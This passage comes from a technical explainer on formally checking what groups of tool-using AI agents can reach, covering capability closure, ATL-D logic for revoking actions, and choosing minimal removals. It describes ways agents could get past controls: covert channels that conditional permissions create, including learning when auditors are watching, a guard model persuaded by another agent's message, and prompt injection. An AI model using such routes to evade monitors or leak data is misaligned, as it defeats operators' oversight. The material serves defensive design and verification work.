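To prevent this, the operator would have to block the ability to read payments wherever it arises, or disable rule 2. A removal may shrink the closure but leave another minimal unsafe set intact, so the operator needs to choose removals that together break every such set.

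### When a rule changes

Companies often add and withdraw tools, and each change may add or delete rules. Suppose the current closure is C and a new rule S → T appears. If C lacks any of the inputs in S, the rule cannot fire and the closure stays the same. If C contains all of S, the analyst adds T to C and resumes the worklist, which gives the same closure as recomputing from scratch.

Deleting a rule cannot add anything to the closure, so a safe set stays safe. The same is true when an agent leaves. Some of the deleted rule's outputs may have another source, so removing them all could give the wrong closure. To find the new closure, Spera proposes DRed ("delete and re-derive"), a standard database method. It first removes everything whose derivation used the deleted rule, then restores whatever the remaining rules can still produce.

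In the telecom example, suppose the company deletes rule 1. An agent that starts with intent classification and customer lookup can then no longer read billing or query the catalogue. It also can't apply credit, provision services or export in bulk, because those abilities depended on the first two. Nothing can restore these abilities, so the agent is now safe. The original billing agent loses the catalogue and service provision but keeps bulk export, because it holds billing access directly.

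Spera's argument that DRed is much faster than starting again does not apply to the basic safety question. The stated time for an update is O(|Δ|(n + mk)), where |Δ| is the number of affected items, while a fresh closure takes only O(n + mk). The saving would come in a larger report that Spera calls the audit surface, which may need a separate closure for every ability that the agents might acquire. To prove the saving, Spera constructs a series of examples in which rebuilding the report supposedly takes time proportional to n². However, the agents in those examples can already reach everything, so there are no further acquisitions to evaluate and rebuilding does not take that long. DRed may still save time on the report, but these examples do not show that it does.

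Spera also treats prompt injection, in which hostile text steers an agent, as an attempt to add a rule whose inputs are already available and whose output is forbidden. Checking the rule would work however the attacker worded the request, which is an advantage over filtering text. But the system must first translate the tool call into the right rule, and a call to a general tool such as a shell could correspond to almost any rule.

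### Claims that fail

Some of the other results have errors that would matter to anyone building on them. Spera states that deciding whether a set B is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution, but a simple test decides it in polynomial time. The test computes cl(B) and confirms that it contains a forbidden outcome, then removes each ability in turn and confirms that the closure of the rest contains none. Closure is monotone, so there is no need to try removing several abilities at once, and the test takes only |B| + 1 closure runs. If the problem were also coNP-complete, this test would prove that P = NP, which is a major open question in computer science.

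Finding one minimal unsafe set is also easy. The analyst starts with an unsafe pool and tries dropping each ability once, restoring it only if its loss made the pool safe. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard because there may be a huge number of them. If a forbidden outcome requires 20 steps, and agents can complete each step with either of two abilities, the 40 starting abilities form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets. Finding the smallest unsafe set among the abilities that agents hold is also hard, since it includes the hitting-set problem as a special case, and nobody knows a fast general method for that problem. An operator can check whether one particular coalition is safe by running a single closure, without listing the sets.

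A second error concerns the gain from adding abilities, which is the number of new items in the closure. Spera relies on a theorem that this gain is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns and an ability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The three-item example is a counterexample. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one item alone but three together, so u₂ adds two items once u₁ is present. The same rules that make safe sets unsafe in combination also break diminishing returns.

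This undermines Spera's guarantee that a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the ability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. For example, one rule might turn x₁ and x₂ together into 100 new items, while z₁ and z₂ each unlock one item alone. If two abilities can be chosen, the greedy method picks z₁ and z₂ for a gain of 4, while x₁ and x₂ would have gained 102.

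A dangerous ability can also rank highly, because the ranking leaves forbidden outcomes out of the count but does not exclude abilities that lead to them. For a telecom agent that can only classify intent, customer lookup ranks first with a gain of seven permitted abilities, even though it also makes bulk export reachable. Anyone using the ranking should test each candidate for safety before giving it to an agent.

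The audit surface is also incomplete, although Spera says it certifies every ability an agent could safely acquire. It contains abilities reachable only through rules with several inputs, single missing inputs that would let a rule fire, and the additions with the largest gains. A calculator that is neither an input nor an output of any rule would be safe to add, but it isn't in either of the first two groups, and its gain is only one, so a short ranking will leave it out. The First-Step Lemma, which supports the completeness claim, fails for the same kind of ability. This gap affects planning more than safety, since the missing ability doesn't make any others reachable.

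These errors don't affect the closure calculation, the three-item proof, the coalition criterion, the update rule for new rules, or Spera's result that the safety check is P-complete. P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time but are probably hard to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. Even so, one linear-time run should be quick for a company with thousands of rules.

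### How common multi-input steps are

Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, to find out how often real tool use involves rules with several inputs. Spera reports that 42.6% of the sequences (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained at least one step that depended on two or more earlier results together. The rate was 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench. An automatic rule identified the dependencies, and reviewers checked a tenth of the cases, with substantial agreement. The same team processed both benchmarks, and the planned comparison with independently labelled data was pending.

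The figure is decent evidence that a graph of single-input arcs would misrepresent a lot of ordinary tool use, where a typical dependency might be a booking that needs both a date and a price. It is not evidence about harm, including how often two safe agents become unsafe together, because nobody marked any outcome in the data as forbidden.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* misreports a software error rate as a rate of unsafe combinations. Spera describes the 900 sequences as sessions from the 12-ability telecom system, and says that in 38.2% of those with such dependencies, two safe sets combined to reach a forbidden outcome. The 38.2% is the error rate of one kind of planning software, which ran steps without all of their required inputs. Planning software based on the hypergraph had an error rate of zero, but it waits for every input by design, so this result shows only that the program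 followed its specification.

A dependency in the data also doesn't establish a rule in the model. A record of tool calls may show that a step needed two inputs, but a rule means that any group with those inputs can carry out the step. The telecom rules seem to confuse the two. Rule 1 lets any agent that can classify a request read billing records, which might describe the usual order of work at a call centre but would be an odd permission policy. If reading billing records needs its own permission, the rule is wrong, and so are the alarms about the service and payment agents, which can read those records only through that rule. The alarm about the billing agent would remain, because that agent has direct access. Analysts should check that each rule's inputs are enough to produce its output, not only that they normally come first.

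### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that members of a coalition share everything freely. It gives the same verdict on R and M whether they exchange messages all day or have no channel between them. An analyst can correct this by naming the holder of each ability and making channels inputs to rules. Leaving C aside, the routes by mail become:

- {R reads records, R can message M} → {M has a record}
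- {R reads records, R and M share the drafts folder} → {M has a record}
- {M has a record, M can send external mail} → {record outside the company}

The abilities and channels in place now contain two minimal unsafe sets, one that uses messages and one that uses the folder. Cutting direct messages breaks only the first. This correction requires a longer list of rules.

Abilities in the model are never used up. If a single-use approval could release either of two payments, the closure would contain both, although the agents could make only one of them. Closure only adds abilities, so the model, like Parisel's graph, cannot represent a rule that R may send external mail only until it opens a customer record. Spera acknowledges that the framework does not directly capture revocable abilities or rules that fire only with some probability.

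The model also does not track individual pieces of data. If M is allowed to read one confidential file and send public newsletters, a rule that combines reading with sending will flag M even if the file never enters a newsletter. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by attaching the limits to each piece of data as it passes between tools, but this works only for data movements that its software can detect.

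These simplifications all tend to exaggerate what a group can do, so a finding of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. A finding of "safe" is reliable only if the list of rules is complete, because a single missing rule can hide a real route. The model also assumes that nobody interferes while the coalition works, so it cannot show whether a monitor or another agent could stop it in time.

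## Checking what a group can still force after a removal

Closure shows what a group of agents could reach if nobody interfered. Companies often rely on someone to interfere, such as an agent that reviews payments and can cancel them. Logicians study these cases by treating the agents as players in a game, where a group has an ability only if it can succeed whatever the other players do. Unlike closure, these models also show that when an operator takes an action away from one agent, other agents may gain the power to force an outcome.

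### Agents as players

Suppose agent A can request a payment, agent B can approve it, and agent G, a guard, can cancel it. Each can also wait. The system starts in a state called "open", and in every round the three agents choose their actions at the same time. If A requests, B approves and G waits, the system moves to a second state, "paid", and stays there. After any other combination, it remains open.

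This is a small concurrent game structure, the model that *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) uses for systems whose parts make their own choices. Such a structure has a finite set of players and a finite set of states, each labelled with the facts that hold in it. Every player has at least one move in every state, and a transition function gives the next state for each combination of moves. Only one of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in the open state leads to payment.

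A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's next move from the states visited so far. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the expression ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ followed by a goal means that the agents in S have strategies that guarantee the goal, whatever everyone else does. The goal can concern the next state, every state from now on ("always") or some state sooner or later ("eventually"). It can also require one fact to hold until another does. Alur and colleagues explain the operator as a contest in which a protagonist first chooses moves for the members of S, and an antagonist then chooses moves for everyone else. In the open state:

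- ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ eventually paid is false, because G can cancel in every round.
- ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ always not paid is true, for the same reason.
- ⟨⟨A, B, G⟩⟩ eventually paid is true, because G can choose to wait.

*Logic for Social Software* (Pauly, 2001) develops Coalition Logic to analyse voting procedures and similar social processes. The formula [C]φ means that the agents in C have a joint strategy for ensuring that φ holds in the next state, after a single round. A second operator covers goals that a group can reach at some time in the future. A central principle of the logic is that if two groups with no members in common can guarantee φ and ψ respectively, the combined group can guarantee both.

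### Granting and revoking actions

ATL describes one fixed model, whereas an operator wants to compare a system before and after a change. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, extend it to ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), which has operators for granting and revoking actions. The formula

[condition : action → agents]⁻ goal

means that the goal holds once the operator has removed the action from those agents in every state where the condition is true. A plus sign in place of the minus sign means that the agents gain the action. A further expression, has(a, α), is true in a state where agent a has action α. The effect of taking "cancel" away from the guard is therefore

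[⊤ : cancel → {G}]⁻ ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ next paid

where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. This formula is true in the open state, because A can request and B can approve, and G can now only wait.

A removal in ATL-D disables transitions and a grant enables them, but neither changes what a combination of actions would do. The model therefore has to give a result for every combination from the start, including those that no agents can currently carry out. Two removals in the payment example give very different results:

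| In the open state | No removal | "Cancel" removed from G | "Approve" removed from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can force payment | No | Yes | No |
| A, B and G together can force payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| G can prevent payment for ever | Yes | No | Yes |
| B can prevent payment for ever | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Taking "approve" from B stops everyone, but A and B gain a power they did not have if G loses "cancel". This could easily happen by accident, because an operator applying least privilege might notice that G has hardly ever cancelled a payment and withdraw the permission as unused.

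This pattern holds for any goal that is a plain fact about states. Removing actions from a group's members cannot give the group more power, because every strategy it has afterwards was already available. Removing actions from agents outside the group cannot reduce its power, because its old strategies still work and now face fewer countermoves. A finding that A and B cannot force a payment can therefore no longer be relied on once any other agent loses an action. This problem does not arise with closure, because removing an ability from a pool never adds to what the pool can produce.

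Conditions can express rules that closure and Parisel's graph leave out. In the company with the records agent R and the mail agent M, the update [record opened : send mail → {R}]⁻ stops R from sending external mail once it has opened a customer record. A condition can also refer to abilities, so an operator could remove the mail action from R in exactly the states where R could force a leak in the next step.

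Galimullin and colleagues illustrate both kinds of update with two robots that carry an oxygen tank around a circuit. Moving left takes them from the salon to the balcony, then to the room of a patient called Bob, then back to the salon. Moving right takes them the other way. The tank moves only if both robots choose the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 can only go left, so they need two steps to get from the salon to Bob, via the balcony. If the operator grants "right" to robot 2, they can reach Bob in one step.

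The balcony is warm, and the tank should not go there before it reaches Bob. After granting "right" to robot 2, the operator removes "left" from robot 1 everywhere except in Bob's room. From the salon, robot 1 must now choose "right". If robot 2 also chooses "right", the tank reaches Bob, and if it chooses "left", the tank stays in the salon. The tank therefore cannot reach the balcony first. Without the grant, the same removal would also keep the tank off the balcony, but robot 1 could choose only "right" and robot 2 only "left", so Bob would never get his oxygen.

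An operator cannot predict the effects of removing an action from an ordinary ATL description of the system, because ATL formulas do not mention actions by name. Galimullin and colleagues prove this with two models of a single agent that has two actions, α and β. In the first model, α keeps the agent where it is and β takes it to a new state. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The same ATL formulas are true in both models, but removing β prevents the agent from moving in the first and not in the second.

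### A removal that silently fails

In ATL-D, every agent must have at least one action in every state, since the game cannot continue otherwise. If a removal would leave an agent with no action in some state, the agent keeps all its actions in that state. Nothing in the result shows that the removal failed, so someone building a model in a hurry can miss it.

Suppose a modeller lists "approve" as B's only action, thinking of B as an agent that either approves or does nothing. Removing "approve" would leave B's list empty, so B keeps it, and the checker reports that payment is still possible. Someone would probably investigate this false alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous. If "cancel" is the only action listed for the guard G, G cancels in every round of the model. Trying to remove "cancel" changes nothing, and the checker reports that no payment can ever happen. In the real system,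 G could not stop a payment after losing its right to cancel.

The rule also affects removals of several actions at once. If B can approve or reject, and one update removes both, B keeps both. If two updates remove them one after the other, the first succeeds and the second fails, so the order determines which action B keeps. Galimullin and colleagues considered removing only some of the actions in such cases, but this would require ranking each agent's actions, and they leave it for future work.

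Giving every agent a "wait" action in every state avoids all of these problems, provided that no update ever removes it. Waiting in the model must have the same effect as doing nothing in the real system. If the company's software approves any request that B has not rejected within an hour, B's waiting amounts to approval, and removing B's "approve" action will not stop a payment. It is also worth checking that a removal has worked. After removing "approve" from B, the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always not has(B, approve) should be true, where ∅ is the group with no members. The formula holds only if B lacks the action in every state the system could reach from then on.

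### How the check runs

The ATL-D algorithm first builds the changed model and then applies the usual method for ATL. To check whether A and B can eventually force payment after G loses "cancel", it takes these steps:

1. Find the states in which the update's condition holds. Here the condition is ⊤, so it holds in both.
2. For each agent and state, collect the actions to remove. For G this is "cancel".
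3. Delete them, unless that would leave the agent with nothing. G still has "wait", so "cancel" goes.
4. Start with the set of states where the goal already holds, which contains only "paid". Add every state from which A and B can force the next state to be in the set, and repeat until the set stops growing.

In the last step, the algorithm adds the open state, because requesting and approving now leads to payment whatever G does. In the original model, the set never grows beyond "paid", because G can answer any move with "cancel". The procedure resembles closure, except that each new step has to succeed however the other agents respond.

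Galimullin and colleagues prove that model checking ATL-D is P-complete, the same complexity as for ATL, so the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. But the model can be enormous. The payment system uses four actions, so a full ATL-D model of it lists 4³ = 64 combinations for each state, including ones in which G requests a payment. Ten agents with 20 actions between them would need 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations for each state. Alur and colleagues also note that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of a system's description. A system described by 30 yes-or-no facts, for example, can have more than a billion states.

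### "Cannot force" and "cannot happen"

Before any removal, A and B cannot force a payment, but a payment can still happen because G might wait at the wrong moment. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) gives "cannot force" its own operator and works out its rules. A group is unable to force an outcome if, for every joint action it might take, the other agents have some response that avoids the outcome. They may not choose that response, so Wang warns that proving a system cannot force harm does not fully guarantee safety.

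The two notions coincide when the group contains every agent. Nobody is then left to oppose it, so the group can force an outcome exactly when some combination of moves leads there. In symbols, for a forbidden outcome f and the set N of all agents,

not ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ eventually f is equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always not f.

The right-hand side means that f never happens, whatever anyone does. Wang proves the one-step version of this equivalence. The version for longer runs follows from Alur and colleagues' observation that ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ means "on some path" and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all paths".

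If a group cannot bring about an outcome, neither can any smaller group within it, so this one formula covers every coalition. With ten agents, it replaces 1,023 separate checks. Further removals might overturn a finding of "cannot force", but they cannot overturn this result, because they only take away possible paths. A larger group may still be able to bring about an outcome that the smaller groups within it cannot, for the same reason that two safe sets of abilities can have an unsafe union.

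Whether the weaker finding is enough depends on the agents outside the group. If G is an ordinary program that cancels every payment above a limit, it makes sense to treat it as an opponent of A and B. If G is a language model, it may not refuse every time, and a message from A might persuade it to wait. It is then safer to count G as a possible member of the group, which for this system means requiring that payment cannot happen.

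Even when a group cannot force an outcome, its opponents may also be unable to prevent it. Wang's example is matching pennies, in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Neither player can force a match, and neither can force a mismatch. Suppose that A can send a payment through either of two gateways and that G can block only one gateway in each round. ATL's strategies involve no chance, and for each of A's strategies there is a sequence of blocks that stops every attempt, so under ATL A cannot force a payment, even over many rounds. But if A picks a gateway at random each time, and G cannot see the choice before blocking, each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. After ten rounds, the chance that at least one payment has gone through is about 99.9%.

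In a second paper, *Beyond Ability*, Wang (2026) argues that simple inability is too coarse and defines "full inability" as a group being unable to force either an outcome or its opposite. In the payment example, B cannot force a payment but can prevent one by waiting, so B does not meet this condition. Wang suggests full inability as a criterion for containing an AI system, reasoning that a system able to guarantee that no breach happens might use this power as leverage.

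Impossibility is a better requirement than full inability for outcomes that must never happen, such as a customer record leaving the company or a forbidden payment. If a breach is impossible, every group can trivially guarantee that there will be no breach, so no group is fully unable and the safest possible design fails the test. Full inability suits matters that an agent should have no control over in either direction, such as whether an auditor selects its work for review.

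All of this assumes that each combination of moves has exactly one result. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) argue that this assumption and two others are too strong for many situations. In one of their examples, two agents can throw a vase out of a window, and the vase may or may not break. All the agents together cannot guarantee that it breaks, even though it can. In a model with chance results, the formula with N therefore no longer establishes that an outcome is impossible. The formula with ∅ is the better one to use because it covers every possible result and so still establishes this.

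### When agents cannot see everything

So far every agent has known the current state. Galimullin and colleagues drop this assumption in ATEL-D, which extends ATL-D with knowledge. For each agent, the model records which states the agent cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same actions in any two such states, because otherwise it could tell them apart by checking which actions it has. It must also follow a uniform strategy, which picks the same action in both states. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the agent cannot tell apart from the current one.

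If an operator removes an action only in states where some condition holds, the affected agent learns whether the condition holds by checking which actions it still has. In ATEL-D, the operator can also name other agents who learn this. An unconditional removal gives no such information because it applies in every state.

Suppose the operator removes external mail from M whenever R has a customer record open. M can then tell whether R has one open. If R can open and close records freely, it can use them to send M a message one bit at a time, even after the operator has cut every ordinary channel between the two. While trying to prevent a leak, the operator has created a covert channel of the kind Kemmerer's table is meant to find, with M's mail permission as the shared resource. A condition such as "an audit is in progress" would have a similar drawback, since the agent would know when auditors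 were watching.

The second version of the oxygen-tank example shows how such information affects what agents can do. Robot 1 can detect the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong only in Bob's room, so it cannot tell the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 has a temperature sensor and cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. The operator tries three ways of granting "right" to robot 2 so that they can get from the salon to Bob in one step:

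| Where robot 2 gains "right" | Who learns the condition | Result according to Galimullin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Both robots, but it tells them nothing | Cannot reach Bob in one step |
| Everywhere except Bob's room | Robot 2, which now knows it is in the salon | Cannot, because robot 1 may still be on the balcony for all it knows |
| Only in the salon | Both robots | Can reach Bob in one step |

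The first two results do not follow from the paper's definitions, which require a uniform strategy to succeed only from the actual state. Starting in the salon, both robots can follow the rule "always go right", which is uniform and takes them straight to Bob, even if they don't know that it will. The table is correct only under a stricter reading, in which the strategy has to work from every state the robots consider possible.

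The looser reading is more cautious for safety checks, because an agent that does not know where it is may still choose the harmful action by luck. Under the stricter reading, a checker would report that this agent cannot force the harm. The stricter reading is more useful for legitimate tasks, where an operator wants to be sure that the agents know how to do their work.

ATEL-D also assumes that agents have no memory beyond the current state. Suppose an agent has to press "submit" on one screen and "confirm" on the next, but the two screens look identical to it. Without memory, the agent must choose the same action both times, so the checker will report that it cannot complete the form. An agent that remembers pressing "submit" can complete it. Language-model agents usually keep a record of their earlier steps, so a modeller should include whatever they might remember in the state.

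With this restriction, Galimullin and colleagues show that checking ATEL-D is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. A program could solve problems in this class in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. Their algorithm works out the effects of each update before checking any formula that depends on that update. It then guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and checks the remaining paths. The older logic of knowledge and strategy that ATEL-D extends has the same complexity, so the updates do not raise it. Alur and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable in general if agents have partial information and can use their whole history, so no program can solve every case.

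### Related logics

Long before ATL-D, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied how to make a group of agents behave well by ruling out some of their actions. They called such restrictions social laws. In a later version by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, a social law consists of a goal and a list of the actions each agent may not take in each state. Galimullin and colleagues prove that ATL-D can reproduce the effect of any such law on a finite model, provided every state has its own label that the update's conditions can refer to. Finding a law or an update that achieves a goal is harder than checking one. A recent paper on finding laws, *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), encodes what agents can force under a law as a set of numerical constraints.

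The word "law" could mislead an operator, because a law in these models removes the prohibited action, so no agent can take it. The results therefore apply to a tool call that the host refuses, but not to an instruction in a prompt.

Galimullin and colleagues compare their logic with several others that change abilities in different ways. The logics in two earlier papers by Galimullin and Ågotnes change a group's power directly. One gives a single agent new actions that determine the result whatever the other agents do. The other can redirect transitions and create new states, which makes checking harder. Both cover only the next step, so they can't show what a change leads to later.

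In obstruction logics, one player moves through a graph while an opponent disables some of its transitions, each at a cost. This suits a monitor with a limited budget for blocking actions during a run, whereas ATL-D suits an operator who sets permissions beforehand. Capacity ATL gives each agent a capacity, which is a set of actions, and can express what agents know about their own capacities. It has no logical operators for granting or revoking capacities.

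ATL-D has the advantage that an operator can use a single formula to specify a sequence of grants and removals and check the result. However, these updates always come from outside the system. Galimullin and colleagues leave for future work the case where agents grant or forbid one another actions.

### From language-model agents to finite models

The biggest limitation of applying these logics to language-model agents is that the modeller must list every action in advance. An agent with a shell can write new programs, so the modeller has to group an unlimited range of commands into a few broad actions, such as "read a file" or "send data out". As with closure, a missing entry can hide a real route, so a finding of "cannot happen" applies to the real agents only if the listed actions cover everything they can do.

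Messages raise a similar problem. Two emails from R to M might be identical except that one includes a sentence that persuades M to ignore its instructions, but a model with a single "send message" action treats them as the same. The modeller can allow for this by letting M take any of its available actions after any message. This will produce some false alarms, but it will not hide a route that depends on persuasion.

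The logics also assume perfect coordination, since a group counts as able to force an outcome whenever its members have suitable strategies, regardless of how they would agree on them. Real agents may fail to coordinate, so A and B might never make a payment that the logic says they can force. An operator can accept this overestimate in a safety check, but a positive result is not evidence that a legitimate workflow will run reliably.

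Agents in a real system rarely act in neat rounds, so Alur and colleagues add a player, the scheduler, that chooses which agent acts next. If the scheduler is outside the group under study, it counts as an opponent and could prevent A from ever requesting a payment by never giving A a turn. The checker would then report that A and B cannot force a payment, even if nobody can cancel one. To rule this out, the modeller adds fairness constraints, which require the scheduler to keep giving every agent turns.

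One of Li and Ju's objections to the usual models also applies to software agents: the actions available to an agent may depend on what others do at the same moment, as when two people want to sit on the only chair. Two agents that want to lock the same file are in the same position. The usual remedy is to model each action as an attempt that may fail. Li and Ju object that every action would then count as available, and that the outcome of two simultaneous attempts may not be fixed. The first problem matters less for tool calls, because an agent can submit a request at any time and the host decides whether to carry it out. The second remains if two requests arrive together and chance determines which one succeeds. A model can represent that chance with a scheduler, and checking that the forbidden outcome cannot happen then covers both orders.

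This work lets an operator model limits that closure leaves out, such as an approval that allows only one payment. The state records whether an agent has used the approval. The logics are probably most useful for a small part of a system where the order of steps and the power to intervene matter, such as approving payments or publishing software. For a large collection of tools, closure is an easier first check.

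Galimullin and colleagues name three model checkers for ATL and its extension with knowledge: MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN. STV is designed for strategies under imperfect information. Researchers have used these logics to verify electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

All three tools predate ATL-D, but they can check a removal without ATL-D's update operators. For the payment system, the operator keeps two copies of the model, deletes "cancel" from G's actions in one, and runs the same formulas on both. The formulas should cover groups that lost nothing, because those are the groups a removal can strengthen.

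## Choosing which abilities or channels to remove

An operator who finds that a group can reach a forbidden outcome can usually choose among several removals. Taking every ability from every agent would stop nearly any outcome, but it would also end the agents' legitimate work. The operator therefore wants the removal that disrupts that work least while still being sufficient, meaning that no coalition can reach the outcome afterwards. In the company with the records agent R, the mail agent M and the code agent C, the possible removals are few enough to search by hand. Larger systems need a program, and researchers have studied closely related searches in logic and in access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what.

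### Counting the coalitions that can leak

R, M and C form seven coalitions: each agent alone, the three pairs and the full group. The count below uses the company as first described, where C can connect to any outside address and the agents affect one another only through messages. A coalition can leak a customer record if some member can read records, some member can send data out of the company, and the record can get from the first to the second without passing through an agent outside the coalition. The first five rows are cumulative.

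| Change | Coalitions that can leak | Number | Can the monthly summary go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R; R and M; R and C; all three | 4 | Yes |
| R loses external mail | R and M; R and C; all three | 3 | Yes, through M |
| C loses network access | R and M; all three | 2 | Yes, through M |
| Channel between R and M cut | All three | 1 | Only if C passes it on |
| Channel between R and C cut | None | 0 | No |
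| Instead of the two cuts, M limited to approved recipients | None | 0 | Yes, through M |

At the start, R can leak records alone, so every coalition that includes R can leak them. M and C cannot leak records, even together, because neither can read them. Once R loses external mail, it needs M's mail or C's network connection to leak a record. Removing C's connection leaves only M's mail. Cutting the channel between R and M stops those two from leaking records together, but in the full group R can still send the record to C, which can forward it to M. Cutting the channel between R and C closes this route, but it also leaves R unable to deliver the summary to anyone.

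Limiting M to approved recipients works better, provided that the agents can't edit the list and that a record in an approved recipient's inbox doesn't count as a leak. The second condition holds if the summary goes only to the company's own directors. If the list includes an outside auditor, M could still mail the auditor a record, so the operator would have to restrict the content too, for instance by having the host send only a summary that a person has approved.

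The number of coalitions that could leak information is a poor measure of the remaining risk. When it falls from four to one, the company still runs all three agents in the remaining coalition, so a leak is still possible. The count is more useful for showing how many agents a leak would require.

### Hitting sets

The same result follows from listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are the sets of abilities that reach a forbidden outcome but become safe if any one member is taken away. With channels included as members, the company starts with five:

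- R's access to records, R's mail
- R's access to records, the channel between R and M, M's mail
- R's access to records, the channel between R and C, C's network access
- R's access to records, the channel between R and C, the channel between C and M, M's mail
- R's access to records, the channel between R and M, the channel between M and C, C's network access

A removal is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one member of every minimal unsafe set contained in the agents' abilities and channels. Such a removal is called a hitting set for those sets. This condition follows from the coalition criterion, which also appears in Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026).

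R's access to records is a hitting set by itself, since it appears in all five. If R keeps that access, R's mail has to go, and the operator has four ways to finish the job without removing more than necessary:

- Remove M's mail and C's network access.
- Cut both of R's channels.
- Remove M's mail and cut both of C's channels.
- Remove C's network access and cut both of M's channels.

All of these removals end the summary task, because every way of sending the summary uses the same abilities as some way of leaking a record. Removing any other combination of these abilities and channels would not block every leak and still allow the task.

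The operator can avoid this by dividing the abilities more finely. If M's mail is split into "mail approved recipients" and "mail anyone else", only the second belongs to an unsafe set. Removing it along with R's mail and C's network access takes at least one ability out of every unsafe set and still allows the summary (last row of the table). Before concluding that safety and a task are incompatible, an operator should check whether any ability on the list covers both harmless and harmful uses.

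### Every holder must lose it

When agents pool everything, removing an ability works only if every agent that has it loses it. To break the unsafe set {read records, send external mail}, the operator can remove record reading from R or external mail from both R and M. The loss from removing an ability is therefore the sum of the losses from removing it from each agent that has it.

An operator can write the search as an integer program, a standard kind of optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let x(a) be 1 if the operator removes item a and 0 otherwise, where an item is a channel or one agent's hold on one ability, and let c(a) be the cost of removing it. The problem is then to

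minimize Σ c(a)·x(a), such that Σ x(a) ≥ 1 over the members of each minimal unsafe set.

The operator can fix x(a) = 0 for anything a legitimate task needs. The solution also depends heavily on the weight given to each removal. If all removals had equal weight, the minimum-weight solution for the company would be to take the records away from R, which is a single removal but stops all work on them.

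Finding a minimum-weight hitting set is hard in general, but some cases are much easier. In the company's case, each unsafe set is a path that one record could take from the database to the outside. The minimum-weight set that blocks every path is a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time. This method does not work when an outcome requires several things at once, such as two parts of an access code held by different agents.

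A hitting set is also guaranteed to break only the sets on the list used to compute it. In the telecom example, the gate's removal failed because the list was missing {classify intent, look up customer}. Removing intent classification from every agent as well would have broken that set, but it would have stopped most of the customer service work. Even the least disruptive removal that is sufficient may therefore stop a lot of useful work.

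### Searching for an update

ATL-D is a strategic logic for checking what agents can force after an operator grants or removes actions. Galimullin and colleagues call its version of the search the bounded update existence problem. Given a finite model, a starting state, a goal formula φ and a number n, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of grants and removals, of total size at most n, makes φ true in that state.

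The goal should mention the legitimate task as well as the forbidden outcome. For the company, a suitable goal would be

(⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always not leaked) and (⟨⟨R, M⟩⟩ eventually summary sent).

The first half of the goal requires that no leak can happen, whatever anyone does, and the second half requires that R and M can still get the summary out. If the goal were only the first half, an update that left every agent able only to wait would satisfy it.

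Galimullin and colleagues suggest the bound n for cases where an operator wants an economical change. But n limits only the length of the update as written, and a short update can still prevent a lot of work. Removing R's access to records everywhere takes a very short formula. Removing M's mail only under certain conditions takes a longer one but preserves more. A search for the shortest update could therefore favour the one that removes the most.

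The problem is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed update but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Galimullin and colleagues prove this by translating a famous hard problem, 3SAT, into it. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for the variables satisfies them all. One of their examples is

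(p₁ or p₂ or p₃) and (not p₁ or not p₃ or p₄).

The translation uses a model with a single agent and one state for each clause. The agent can move from a clause to the next clause or to any of the clause's three terms, and from a term to a state for its variable. The agent starts without two further actions, which lead from the variable to a state marked "true" and a state marked "false". Granting one of these actions sets the variable's value. The goal formula requires every clause to have a term whose variable can reach the value the term needs but not the other. In the example, granting the "true" action at p₂ and p₄ is enough. A fast method for finding updates would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. The proof for removals alone starts with both actions available, and the update can remove one.

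Social laws are rules that restrict agents' actions. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed in 1995 that finding a law that achieves a goal is NP-complete when the law's conditions mention only simple facts about the current state. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) proves that the search remains NP-complete when conditions can describe what agents can force, such as "R may message M only where M cannot get data out". This holds even when a program has to find several laws at once. The hard part of the proof was showing that a law never needs to be unmanageably long, which follows from a proof that a formula of polynomial size can distinguish any two states that differ in a way that matters.

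Choosing what to remove is hard even when the law can be any size and doesn't have to be the smallest change that works. The goal may require some things to remain possible while others become impossible, so a removal that helps with one part of the goal may spoil another. With 40 candidate removals, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to consider.

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* takes a more practical approach, using a standard language for describing planning problems. Its program searches through possible laws and tests whether each is robust, meaning that agents who follow it can all reach their goals without getting in one another's way. Information from each test helps guide the search. An operator could do something similar by hand, by trying a removal, seeing how the group still succeeds, and choosing the next removal to block that route.

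### Putting a price on removals

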